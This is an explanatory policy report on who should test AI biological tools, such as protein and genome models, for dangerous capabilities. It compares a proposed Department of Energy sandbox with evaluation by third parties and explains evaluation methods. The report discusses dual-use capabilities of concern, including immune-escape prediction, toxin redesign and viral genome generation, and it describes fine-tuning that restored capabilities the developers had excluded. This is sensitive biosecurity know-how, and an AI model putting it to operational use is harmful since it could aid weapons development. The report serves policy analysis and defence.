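# Government-run sandboxes for testing AI biological tools: public versus third-party evaluators

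## What are AI biological tools, and who could test them?

An AI biological tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genome sequences. Researchers use these tools to find drugs, improve vaccines and design enzymes. Some could also help a person make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, and scientists and policymakers disagree about who should test for that risk, and where. Thorough tests may themselves reveal information that a weapon-maker would want. One proposal, aimed at the US Department of Energy, is for the government to run the tests in its own secure computing environment. Companies, non-profit organisations and university groups also test AI models, and there are arguments for giving the job to each of them.

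### Two kinds of model

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is probably the best-known AI biological tool. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Its developers trained it on the measured structures of about 200,000 proteins from a public database, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a technical assessment by a US scientific advisory body.

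A general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, learns mainly from text and handles many tasks, including biology. For example, a student can ask a chatbot built on such a model why a bacterial culture failed to grow and get a readable list of likely causes.

| | Biological tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Protein structures, genomes, other laboratory data | Mainly text, on all subjects |
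| Input | A sequence, a structure or a set of design constraints | A request in ordinary language |
| Output | A predicted structure, a score or a new sequence | Text, code, or actions taken through other software |
| Skill needed | Usually both biology and programming | Little, for basic use |
| Benign example | AlphaFold | ChatGPT |

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but a protein sequence given to a biological tool doesn't reveal what the user wants it for. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that refusal training therefore transfers poorly to biological tools, and that safety has to depend on outside controls such as limits on access. The two kinds of model may also help different people. Some of the experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) convened stressed that general-purpose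 models make biological know-how available to more users. Others worried more about biological tools, which may extend what skilled people can do.

That division depends on the tools staying hard to use, and they are getting easier. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, an unaided user has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, work at a command line, write scripts and interpret technical output. An AI agent, which is a general-purpose model equipped to plan and operate other software, can now do much of this work for the user.

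In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, tested agents built on seven leading models. Many of the agents scored at or near 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. Scores fell when the question described a biological design problem and the agent had to work out which function it needed. The researchers then had the agents run two real tools, one that predicts which mutations help a virus escape antibodies and one that designs proteins. The agents could operate both, but most could not do so every time, and many failures came from mishandled data. The researchers did not check whether any of the designed proteins would work, so their result covers only the opening steps of a design project. It still matters for testing because, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, an agent and a tool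 together may have capabilities that neither has alone. If so, an evaluator who examines only the tool will miss some of the risk.

The distinction between biological tools and general-purpose AI is also becoming less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some large biological models as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt them to many tasks within biology.

### Why testing a biological tool differs from testing a chatbot

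A handful of companies make the leading chatbots, so an evaluator who wants to see one before release knows whom to ask. Biological tools come from a far wider range of developers. The research group Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 biology models, nearly all of them released since September 2024, and its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that universities built the vast majority. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI judged notable, and the catalogue includes little information on what pharmaceutical firms build for their own use. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), which draws on an interview with a RAND researcher, reports that much of what drug and biotechnology companies produce is proprietary, with access already restricted, and that open tools from academia cause more concern.

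Most biological tools are also cheap to make. Where Epoch AI could estimate the computation used to train a model, it ranged from about one day on a single graphics processor to runs costing in the high millions of dollars. Even the largest runs used about a hundred times less computation than those for the leading general-purpose models. A government therefore cannot find risky biological tools by looking for large computing bills. A US rule formerly required developers to report biological models trained with more than a set amount of computation. While it was in force, Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, found that it covered at most three publicly known models.

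Published figures on the openness of these tools seem to conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most biological tools as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters, run it and modify it. Epoch AI found open weights for only about 23% of the models on its list, while Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 82.5% of 57 leading tools had at least one open-source component. The figures differ partly because Epoch AI's list includes many obscure models, while the survey covered only state-of-the-art tools, and partly because published code counts as an open component even when the weights are private. Private weights also limit access less than the 23% figure suggests, because a competent group can often rebuild a small model once its data and design are public. About 58% of Epoch AI's models come with open code for running them, and 46% with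 open training data.

An evaluator who finds a problem in a tool after its open release can warn people about it but cannot undo it. Halstead points out that users can cheaply strip safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, adds that nobody can recall a tool once it is released. Testing only the version that the developers shipped is also not enough, because users can modify it. The makers of Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further on a smaller set of data, and gave it a modest ability in the area the developers had tried to exclude.

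Researchers also commonly fine-tune models for ordinary scientific reasons. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's dataset started from another developer's model, and 58 of them derive from ESM-2, a family of protein models. An evaluator who carefully tests one widely used base model could therefore learn something about dozens of others.

The last difference is what the test looks for. Chatbot testers mostly check whether a model will give non-experts dangerous knowledge that experts already have. Halstead argues that testers of a biological tool may have to find out whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has yet, and that confirming the answer could mean making what the tool describes in a laboratory. That possibility is the main reason for wanting a secure place to do the testing.

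### Evaluations, capabilities of concern and sandboxes

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of whether its safeguards hold. Epoch AI distinguishes this from a risk assessment, in which developers think through possible misuse or consult biosecurity experts, perhaps without running the model. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a documented risk assessment, and only 2.3% have a risk-related evaluation. Large general-purpose models account for 68% of the evaluations, so only about nine of the other models have been evaluated. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report that researchers at several universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety checks, a practice that other parts of the life sciences would not tolerate.

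Evaluators look for capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could materially help someone cause large-scale biological harm. Many tools have none, so it would make little sense to evaluate every tool with equal care. Lee and colleagues set aside software that only displays, labels or analyses existing biological material, and concentrate on tools that predict biological function or generate new designs. Advanced tools also vary in how much concern they raise. In the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools for misuse potential. They rated 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

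Scale of harm makes the definition hard to apply. In 2025 the National Academies found that existing tools could redesign toxins, a threat the Academies expected to stay local, but could not design a virus from scratch. Since then, as Chan and colleagues recount, scientists have used the Evo models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses were viable in the laboratory. No one has published a comparable result for a new human pathogen. Any list of capabilities of concern therefore needs regular revision by people who follow the science closely.

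A sandbox here means an isolated, secured computing environment in which evaluators test models. The National Academies used the word in this sense when they advised the US Department of Defense and the government's AI testing institute to continuously review biological tools, and suggested that the evaluations might take place in a sandbox. Isolation stops the model, or an agent operating it, from affecting outside systems, and keeps the questions, methods and results from leaking.

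Lawyers and regulators also use "sandbox" to mean a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority relaxes its rules for a trial period so that a company can try a new product under supervision. This arrangement can exist without a secured test environment, and vice versa.

### Five possible testers

The developer can usually test a model first, because it has the model before anyone else. Large AI companies now routinely test for biological risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several of them released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after their own testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. But the developer of a biological tool may be a few people in a university department.

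Government institutes are newer. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. The UK has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reported that both institutes were already developing and running tests related to biological risk. Halstead described UK AISI as focused mainly on general-purpose models, with some work on biological tools. Bettelheim and Owens describe the US system as one of voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that Congress has not passed a law giving an agency broad authority over AI.

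Private companies and non-profits make up a third group. RAND, for example, paid for its study of agents from its own income and philanthropic gifts. In that study, the most advanced closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, often declined the riskier questions or ran into content filters. Such results show an evaluator without special access that the safeguards work to some degree, but reveal much less about what the models could do without them.

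A third-party evaluator is any company, non-profit or academic group that is neither the model's developer nor part of government. Academic groups can test any tool they can download, which includes many of those used in biology. They also build many of these tools, so the same laboratory may be the developer of one model and a third-party evaluator of another.

The remaining candidate is a national laboratory, a research laboratory that the government owns. These laboratories and the government institutes are the public evaluators, although calling the US laboratories public needs some explanation.

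### Who owns a national laboratory, and who runs it

Contractors run 16 of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories as federally funded research and development centres, or FFRDCs (Department of Energy, 2015). The department's *Office of Laboratory Policy* defines an FFRDC as a privately operated, federally funded facility that meets a special long-term research need which neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet effectively. The operator may be a university, another non-profit or an industrial firm.

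The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* explains that the government wanted to control the production of fissionable material and still draw on the expertise of universities and industry. The government kept ownership of the sites and hired outside organisations to manage them. Under today's contracts, the government decides what the laboratories work on, and the operator supplies the staff and management. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) adds that the long relationship with one sponsoring agency is supposed to make it easier to recruit and keep scientific staff.

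The laboratories have different kinds of operators. According to a list from the laboratory directors' council, the NLDC (2021), Triad National Security, LLC runs Los Alamos, Princeton University runs a plasma physics laboratory, and Battelle Memorial Institute, a private non-profit, runs Pacific Northwest. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only one that the government both owns and operates.

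Scientists at the other 16 therefore work for contractors, but on government premises and on a programme that the government sets. The contracts have their own conflict-of-interest rules. These scientists can reasonably be called public evaluators, since the department can direct their work in a way it cannot direct an independent company's. But a sandbox at Pacific Northwest would be a government facility run by a private organisation, Battelle. Anyone who wants to keep private organisations away from sensitive tests would have to explain why Battelle is acceptable but a similar non-profit without such a contract is not.

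## What would a government-run sandbox do, and who has proposed one?

Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose proposed a Department of Energy sandbox for biological tools in a short policy memo. Both worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank that joined RAND Europe in rating biological tools for misuse potential. Their memo is one of six in *Bio x AI*, a collection that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) assembled by running a competition and working with the chosen authors for seven weeks. They wrote soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and much of the memo is about how to carry out that order.

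They say little about how the sandbox would work from day to day. Judging by the purposes they give it, staff would load a copy of each tool onto isolated government computers, run the tests there and control which results were released. Experts from universities and companies would help design the tests. The findings would help officials decide which tools need regulation and help intelligence analysts assess what other countries could do with similar tools.

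### Why Moulange and Rose wanted a government programme

The executive order called for evaluating all kinds of AI models for capabilities that could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Moulange and Rose read it as giving agencies 270 days to develop a way to do this for biological tools, and expected the task to be extremely difficult. Universities and companies had made little progress on such tests, and the US and UK governments had concentrated on general-purpose models. Some AI companies had assessed their own models for biological risk, but Moulange and Rose knew of no public evidence that anyone had evaluated a biological tool or red-teamed one (deliberately tried to make it do something harmful).

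Moulange and Rose describe the capabilities of biological tools as entirely dual-use, meaning that the same ability serves good purposes and bad ones, which makes evaluation harder. A tool that predicts which viral mutations would improve a vaccine's targeting can very likely also identify mutations that would help a virus escape the vaccine. Removing a harmful function would often remove the useful one too, so someone has to weigh the danger against the benefit. They thought that agencies and developers were struggling even to say which capabilities were the most worrying, which tools posed significant risks, and how those risks would change as developers built and combined more tools.

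The memo gives two reasons why the government should act. Without tests, the government can't write rules narrow enough to leave harmless tools alone, and an adversary's progress may take it by surprise. The memo compares testing biological tools before release to the responsible development of drugs and medical devices. The comparison is limited because a drug regulator can keep an untested product off the market, while nothing in the memo would let the programme delay a tool's release.

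The Trump administration later rescinded the executive order, as Rivera notes in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025). The 270-day deadline is therefore no longer a reason to build the sandbox, and the remaining reason is the risk from AI biological tools.

Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who also contributed to the FAS collection, proposed lighter oversight. Developers would fill in a checklist during research, development and deployment, giving the model's size, computing use and training data, and any dual-use behaviour they had identified. A small committee at their institution would review the checklists for higher-risk models, and the National Institutes of Health and other funders would receive copies. This could cover many more tools than a sandbox, and most of them pose little danger. But a checklist records only what developers already know about their model,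 and Moulange and Rose wanted a programme that could discover more.

### Objectives, agencies and costs

Moulange and Rose want the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security to run a joint programme called Bio Capability Evaluations. It would have four objectives:

- develop state-of-the-art evaluations for dangerous biological capabilities;
- set up a Department of Energy sandbox for testing these evaluations on a variety of biological tools;
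- produce standards for how evaluations should perform, how to structure them and how to keep them secure;
- use the results to inform intelligence assessments of the biological weapons capabilities that potential adversaries have now.

The sandbox would have two jobs, which Moulange and Rose don't separate. Their objective is to test the evaluations, by checking whether each one gives a sensible answer when staff run it on real tools. Their budget, however, is for a sandbox that conducts "ongoing evaluations" of the tools. A few representative tools, including harmless ones, would be enough to develop a test, but a standing evaluation service would need to obtain each new tool that might be dangerous as developers released it.

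The Department of Energy would draw on its national laboratories, which often evaluate technologies with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear implications and work out how to reduce the risks. Homeland Security would help assess threats and develop the strategy for reducing biological risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards. The Department of Health and Human Services would be the contact for the scientists who build and use the tools, partly because the National Institutes of Health, which it oversees, funds much of the relevant research. Moulange and Rose also want coordination with the Department of Defense and the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, part of the intelligence community.

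The evaluation programme would cost $2 million to start and $2 million a year until 2030, paid from existing intelligence funds. The sandbox would cost another $10 million a year, which Moulange and Rose suggest funding through the annual defence authorisation act. This would bring the total running costs to $12 million a year. They don't divide the $10 million between computers, staff and laboratory work, so it is hard to judge whether it is enough.

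The intelligence funding suits the programme's intelligence objective, but both could interfere with its other uses. Analysts who use the results to judge a rival's weapons capability will probably want to keep them secret, while developers and regulators need to know at least which tools and capabilities caused concern. Moulange and Rose don't discuss who would decide when those needs conflict.

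### The argument from secrecy

Moulange and Rose devote only a couple of sentences to why the government should lead the tests instead of leaving them to outside organisations. A public-private partnership, they argue, would give the government access to diverse expertise while protecting the sensitive contents and output of the evaluations, and this protection is "harder to guarantee with third-party evaluators". With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

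1. Evaluations of dangerous biological capabilities contain sensitive material, such as questions and methods, and can produce sensitive results.
2. Someone who obtained this material could use it to cause harm.
3. Whoever runs the evaluations should therefore be able to guarantee that the material stays protected.
4. That guarantee is harder to obtain from third-party evaluators than from a partnership led by the government.
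5. The government can still get the outside expertise it needs through such a partnership.
6. Therefore the government should lead the evaluations, with academic and industry partners.

Moulange and Rose's argument depends mostly on the comparison between the government and third-party evaluators, and they offer no evidence for it. They don't cite a leak from a private evaluator or compare the security rules that each kind of organisation follows. The claim may still be right, but it needs evidence from other sources.

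Private organisations could still take part in the tests. Moulange and Rose want experts from industry and academia to help produce the evaluations, and those experts would have to see at least some of the sensitive material. The difference between a partner and a third-party evaluator would be who sets the conditions. In a partnership, the government could decide who takes part, what each person sees and where the data stay. A private evaluator might accept similar conditions in a contract, which would make the difference fairly small.

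Moulange and Rose choose the Department of Energy because of what its laboratories know about dangerous technologies. Several agencies have secure computers, so the need for secrecy alone isn't a reason to choose this department, and the proposal also depends on a claim about its expertise.

### The National Academies' "if-then" strategy

The National Academies gave the sandbox more prominent but weaker backing in 2025. The second recommendation in their assessment is that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, develop an "if-then" strategy. The agencies would monitor biological data and the capabilities of AI models, and would respond to specific developments with specific actions. The Academies give four examples.

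| If... | then... |
|---|---|
| researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence | evaluate whether AI models can predict or design virulence |
| good datasets connect the family trees of viruses with how outbreaks spread | look for new models of transmissibility that someone could use to design threats |
| developers build models that infer from genetic sequences how pathogens spread and cause disease | watch for attempts to make existing pathogens more virulent or transmissible |
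| developers build models that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate | assess the risk of bioweapon development |

Half of the examples start from data because the Academies regard data as the best early sign of a new capability. AlphaFold, for instance, depended on a large existing public collection of protein structures. An agency that watches for a comparable dataset on virulence could have a test ready before anyone trains a model on it. This works less well for companies' private datasets, since outsiders may not know they exist.

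The Academies want a trigger to start a risk assessment, not lead straight to restrictions. The assessment would also consider how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how well society could limit the harm.

The last trigger in the table may already be partly met, because scientists have since generated working viruses with the Evo models. Those viruses infect only bacteria, but the Academies' wording isn't limited to viruses that infect people. It is debatable whether the models produce working viruses "predictably", but an agency following the strategy would at least have to decide whether this result calls for an assessment.

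The recommendation contains one sentence on a sandbox: "Evaluation of AI-enabled biological tool capabilities may be conducted in a sandbox environment." The word "may" makes the sandbox optional, and the Academies don't say who should run it. They assign the strategy to the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute, not to the Department of Energy, which they name in several other recommendations. Citing the Academies in support of a Department of Energy sandbox therefore overstates what they wrote.

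The two proposals also differ in how much testing they involve. Moulange and Rose want a facility that tests tools continuously. The Academies' strategy is to monitor continuously and assess more closely when the science crosses a threshold. That would probably need fewer tests, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a threshold has been crossed.

### Later proposals

Several organisations have since taken up parts of the idea. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended government testing of biological tools in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, and Rivera addressed the subject for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published *Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. In August 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Deterrence by Resilience*,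 a wide-ranging biosecurity plan by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues. RAND published *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, by Berke, Lee and colleagues, in December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would create | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Moulange and Rose | A sandbox for evaluating biological tools | Department of Energy |
| CSIS | Tests of the most advanced biological tools, using existing resources | CAISI, with other agencies |
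| Rivera | Computing facilities for developing biological tools and hosting high-risk ones | Department of Energy national laboratories |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Secure infrastructure for evaluating general-purpose and biological models | Not specified |
| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | A hosting and monitoring platform, and a regulator with powers to evaluate models | The federal government for the platform; CAISI as regulator |
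| Berke and colleagues | Capability thresholds linked to policy responses | Public and private decision-makers |

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's proposal comes closest to the original sandbox. The Commission wants secure infrastructure for red-teaming and evaluating specialised biological models before deployment, as well as open-weight models and the leading general-purpose ones. It also wants the datasets, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis. It emphasises cooperation, because AI developers need threat information from the government and agencies need access to commercial models. But it doesn't say whether an agency, a national laboratory or a private organisation should run the facility.

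Rivera, like Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, mainly wants a place to host tools for users. Users would send requests to a hosted tool over the internet and receive the results, but never the model's weights. The host could check who the users are and watch what they do. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that experts think even the number or pattern of requests could be a warning sign. The host could then ask for more proof of identity, refuse to return results, pass the case to a human reviewer or notify law enforcement.

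Open-weight models offer none of these opportunities. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite Evo 1, which outside researchers trained further on the virus data its developers had left out. Other researchers did much the same with Evo 2.

The university groups behind most biological tools can rarely afford the servers and staff needed to host them securely, and Rivera points out that they aren't well placed to judge which applicants to trust. The national laboratories already have powerful computers and experience of protecting classified research. Even so, Rivera thinks that restricting access to today's tools would probably hinder legitimate science more than it would improve security. Rivera wants agencies first to work out which threats involve biological tools and which capabilities would make those threats real.

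A sandbox could help with that priority by showing which tools are dangerous enough to need hosting. The two facilities might share computers, but they would need different kinds of security, because a hosting service has to admit many outside users while a sandbox for sensitive tests should admit very few. Putting both on one system could save money but lose some of the isolation that justifies the sandbox.

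Some tool developers question whether either is necessary. At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a design is not itself a hazard, and that a hazard may arise only when someone makes the molecule. They added that researchers have to screen many designs physically to find one that works. Rivera agrees that this describes current tools but expects better ones to need less screening, and argues that spotting a threat at the design stage is more effective than waiting for the physical harm. The disagreement affects what a sandbox can achieve, because if most designs fail in the laboratory, a facility that contains only computers will produce many alarming designs and its operators will have no way to tell which ones matter.

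The proposals also differ on whether the Department of Energy or CAISI should lead. CSIS favours CAISI, with help from an interagency taskforce that tests AI for national security risks, and from similar institutes abroad. It warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened CAISI and NIST. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI power to issue binding rules on AI and biology, including for biological models too small to meet the computing thresholds used for general-purpose AI. CAISI would consult biologists at the health department, the Department of Energy laboratories and the Department of Defense, and experts from several agencies would work alongside its staff.

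One reason for this consultation, as Rivera notes, is that CAISI has done important work on general-purpose models but may lack some of the biosecurity expertise. Moulange and Rose had already proposed a similar division, with the standards at NIST and the sandbox at the Department of Energy. The later authors disagree with them more about which agency should be in charge than about what each is good at.

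None of these proposals puts a private organisation in charge of testing biological tools. A separate Belfer Center publication comes closer, but for leading general-purpose models. It recommends a market of licensed private auditors who would enforce biosecurity safeguards, while the government defines the safety outcomes and NIST or CAISI supplies technical standards. A similar system for biological tools would need another source of funding, because a university group with a small grant probably could not pay an auditor.

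Berke and colleagues return to the if-then approach, linking particular hazardous capabilities of biological tools to policy responses, including steps policymakers can take before the capability arrives. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in AI-enabled technologies, and that current rules can't respond to a new hazard in near real time. In the National Academies' examples, crossing a threshold mostly leads to more monitoring or assessment, while Berke and colleagues also recommend measures to reduce the risk. Such a system needs someone to establish that a tool has crossed the threshold, which could be done in a sandbox.

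Testing may not always require a secret facility. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* describes an earlier workshop whose participants also favoured if-then thresholds, and called for collaborative test methods and "safe proxy environments". A proxy here is presumably a harmless substitute, such as a safe protein in place of a toxin. If evaluators can learn enough from proxies, less of the test material will be sensitive and fewer tests will need a sandbox.

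### What exists in December 2026

No publicly documented facility at the Department of Energy or CAISI appears to routinely test biological tools for dangerous capabilities, as Moulange and Rose proposed. Government researchers have done individual studies of protein-design tools, but these are not a standing facility. Recent calls for new infrastructure also suggest that no such facility exists. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense said the US had "woefully underinvested" in the capacity to evaluate biological risks from AI.

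Several existing projects partly resemble the proposal. In July 2024 AIwire (2024) reported a partnership between Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI to measure how much GPT-4o helped people complete real biological tasks, and how accurately they did so. The partnership had a national laboratory's biologists evaluate AI, as Moulange and Rose had wanted, but GPT-4o is a general-purpose model rather than a biological tool. That November the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) advised the Department of Energy on the department's "ongoing" red-teaming and safety tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. The department was therefore already doing some relevant testing, although this does not show that it had a facility for testing biological tools.

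The department has also built an AI testbed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to find weaknesses in models intended for running energy systems, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The project shows that the department can set up an AI test environment at one of its laboratories, but people who know how to protect a power grid would not necessarily know how to test a model that designs viruses.

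Two other federal programmes could supply some of the computing. Rivera describes a Department of Energy initiative called FASST and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot led by the National Science Foundation that gives researchers access to computers and data. Both include plans or components for hosting classified or high-risk models. Testing biological tools is not the stated purpose of either programme.

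CAISI's assigned role mostly concerns general-purpose AI. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's plan has CAISI lead evaluations of the most advanced AI models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and other agencies. The Center advised CAISI to focus first on risks that could lead to a pandemic, then identify the capabilities behind them and build tests for those capabilities. That order would also make sense for biological tools, but CAISI would have to look beyond the large developers.

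CAISI already pays for some outside biological expertise. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists a biology research and development contract with CAISI and a part in a contract to deliver biological evaluations for the European Union's AI Office. SecureBio is a non-profit that also evaluates models for leading AI companies and licenses its tests to them. Here a government institute has hired a third-party evaluator, whereas Moulange and Rose would have brought outside experts into a government-run programme.

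Halstead reported that the UK's AI Security Institute has done some work on biological tools, but it is unclear whether the institute has a facility dedicated to them. Moulange and Rose had also pressed the British government on the subject in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper they wrote with Smith and another colleague.

A classified facility could also exist in either country without appearing in public documents. It might serve the intelligence purpose Moulange and Rose had in mind, but it would be much less useful to a university group that wanted to know whether its new model was safe to release.

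## How is a biological tool tested for dangerous capabilities?

Whoever runs it, a test of a biological tool involves roughly the same seven steps:

1. Choose a threat model, which is an account of who might misuse the tool and for what.
2. Name a capability of concern that would help that person.
3. Pick a safe proxy task, meaning a harmless task that needs the same ability.
4. Run the tool on the task.
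5. Compare its score with a baseline, such as an older tool or a human expert.
6. Decide whether a laboratory needs to confirm the result.
7. Interpret the result.

Running the tool requires computers and programming skill, but most of the other steps require biological judgement. A mistake in any of those steps can make a score meaningless, even if it looks precise.

### Deciding what to test for

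The stated threat model in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) is someone who downloads an open genome model and wants help designing a dangerous virus. That person might use the model to generate new sequences, improve a chosen trait, or rank candidates by how harmful they are likely to be. The researchers built roughly one test for each of these uses. They also tested modified versions of the model, because anyone who downloads it can train it further.

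The tests needed depend on who might misuse the tool. Chan and colleagues expect people acting alone to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while an organised group can combine that help with its own skills and equipment. A state already has experts, so a tool may add little to its existing capability, but even a small improvement could matter to a well-equipped weapons programme. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report results separately for different kinds of user.

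The most useful guide to the capabilities themselves is *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, a group based largely at Johns Hopkins University. The paper starts from the kinds of laboratory experiment that scientists and US policymakers already regarded as risky, and matches each kind with an AI capability. One example is predicting or designing viral variants that evade immunity, which was the only capability on the list that researchers had fully achieved and validated at the time. Other researchers had explored the design of more toxic molecules, but only on computers.

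Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test for capabilities instead of checking how a model handles a list of named pathogens. Biologists can now move traits between organisms, so a tool could help create a threat that is on no list. The group also worries that a list makes people less watchful for new dangers. Lists are still clear and easy to follow, and the group accepts that they work well for controlling who can obtain physical samples.

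One proposal is to test for pandemic risks first, because an outbreak of a transmissible disease can keep growing, while the harm from a toxin is limited to the people exposed. Laboratory safety usually has the opposite priority and pays most attention to common, smaller accidents. But a programme that followed the proposed order strictly would be late to test for toxin redesign, which is one of the few harmful things the National Academies found existing tools could already do.

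The capabilities on the list are deliberately general, so someone still has to turn each one into a measurement. Evaluators can test a chatbot with written questions, but a model that reads only DNA needs a computational task. For example, the developers of Evo 2, the large DNA model, adapted ProteinGym, a public collection of laboratory measurements that researchers normally use to compare how well models predict the effects of mutations.

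### A harmless example with numbers

The direct way to test whether a tool can design something dangerous is to have it produce a design and then make it. To avoid this, evaluators look for a proxy task. According to Pannu and colleagues, an ideal proxy would accurately measure the capability of concern while minimizing the risk of an accident, and the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations of this kind.

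Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a protein model predicts the effects of mutations. Drug designers need this ability, and so might someone looking for a more harmful variant of a pathogen. As a safe proxy, the evaluator uses an enzyme found in laundry detergent. A laboratory has made six variants of the enzyme and measured how much activity each keeps after heating. The evaluator gives the model the six sequences without the measurements, asks it to score them, and does the same with an older model as a baseline. The numbers here are invented.

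| Variant | Activity kept after heating | Measured rank | New model's rank | Older model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 85% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 71% | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 60% | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 44% | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| F | 20% | 6 | 6 | 4 |

A common way to compare the rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the formula is

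ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's two ranks. The new model is one place out on four variants, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. For the older model they add up to 18, which gives ρ = 1 − 108/210, or about 0.49.

The new model looks much better, but six variants is a very small sample. A random ranking would match or beat the older model's score of 0.49 about 18% of the time, so that model may have no real ability at this task. It would reach the new model's 0.89 less than 2% of the time. The evaluator would also want to know whether the developers had trained either model on these measurements, since a model trained on them can score well without being able to predict anything new.

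Real tests work the same way but use far more data. Evo 2's developers tested it on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Scientists already knew whether many of these variants were harmful. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* reports that the model predicted with more than 90% accuracy which mutations were harmless and which might cause disease.

A good score on a proxy test doesn't always mean that a tool has the capability of concern. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) tested a method for improving 71 model configurations' predictions about viral proteins. On average, the method raised the rank correlation between predictions and measurements by 0.194 for how much protein cells produce and by 0.150 for the protein's activity. For escape from antibodies, a trait of concern, the gain was only 0.009. Even the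 best configuration's average correlation across the escape measurements was 0.046, which is close to zero. One reason is that a mutation can damage a protein and still help it avoid antibodies.

An evaluator who used protein activity as a proxy for immune escape would therefore have seen a large improvement and probably raised a false alarm. An evaluator could also miss a real danger, because a specialised tool might predict escape well and activity badly. Evaluators have to check a proxy against the trait it stands for before relying on it, and that check may require sensitive data.

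### Leaving pathogen data out of training

Some developers remove certain material from a model's training data to try to keep it from acquiring a dangerous capability. Tests of whether this works are among the few published tests of biological tools for capabilities of concern.

Wei and colleagues built three tests for this purpose. One uses about 10 million viral sequences and measures how well a model predicts each successive letter of the genetic code. Another is a much larger version of the enzyme example, with 156,178 variants of viral proteins from 16 laboratory datasets. The third measures how well a model's internal data can predict the severity of an infection, but it has only 369 records, so its results deserve less confidence. Its small size is an example of a wider shortage. Pannu and colleagues describe data on what biological sequences do as much scarcer than the sequences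 themselves.

The researchers tested a version of Evo 2 trained without data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Its average rank correlation on the protein variants was 0.034, hardly better than guessing. ESM-2, a protein model that many others build on, did clearly better, and its developers had not removed the viral data. The comparison supports the idea that excluding data limits a model, but part of the gap may come from the models' designs, since ESM-2 processes proteins and Evo 2 processes DNA.

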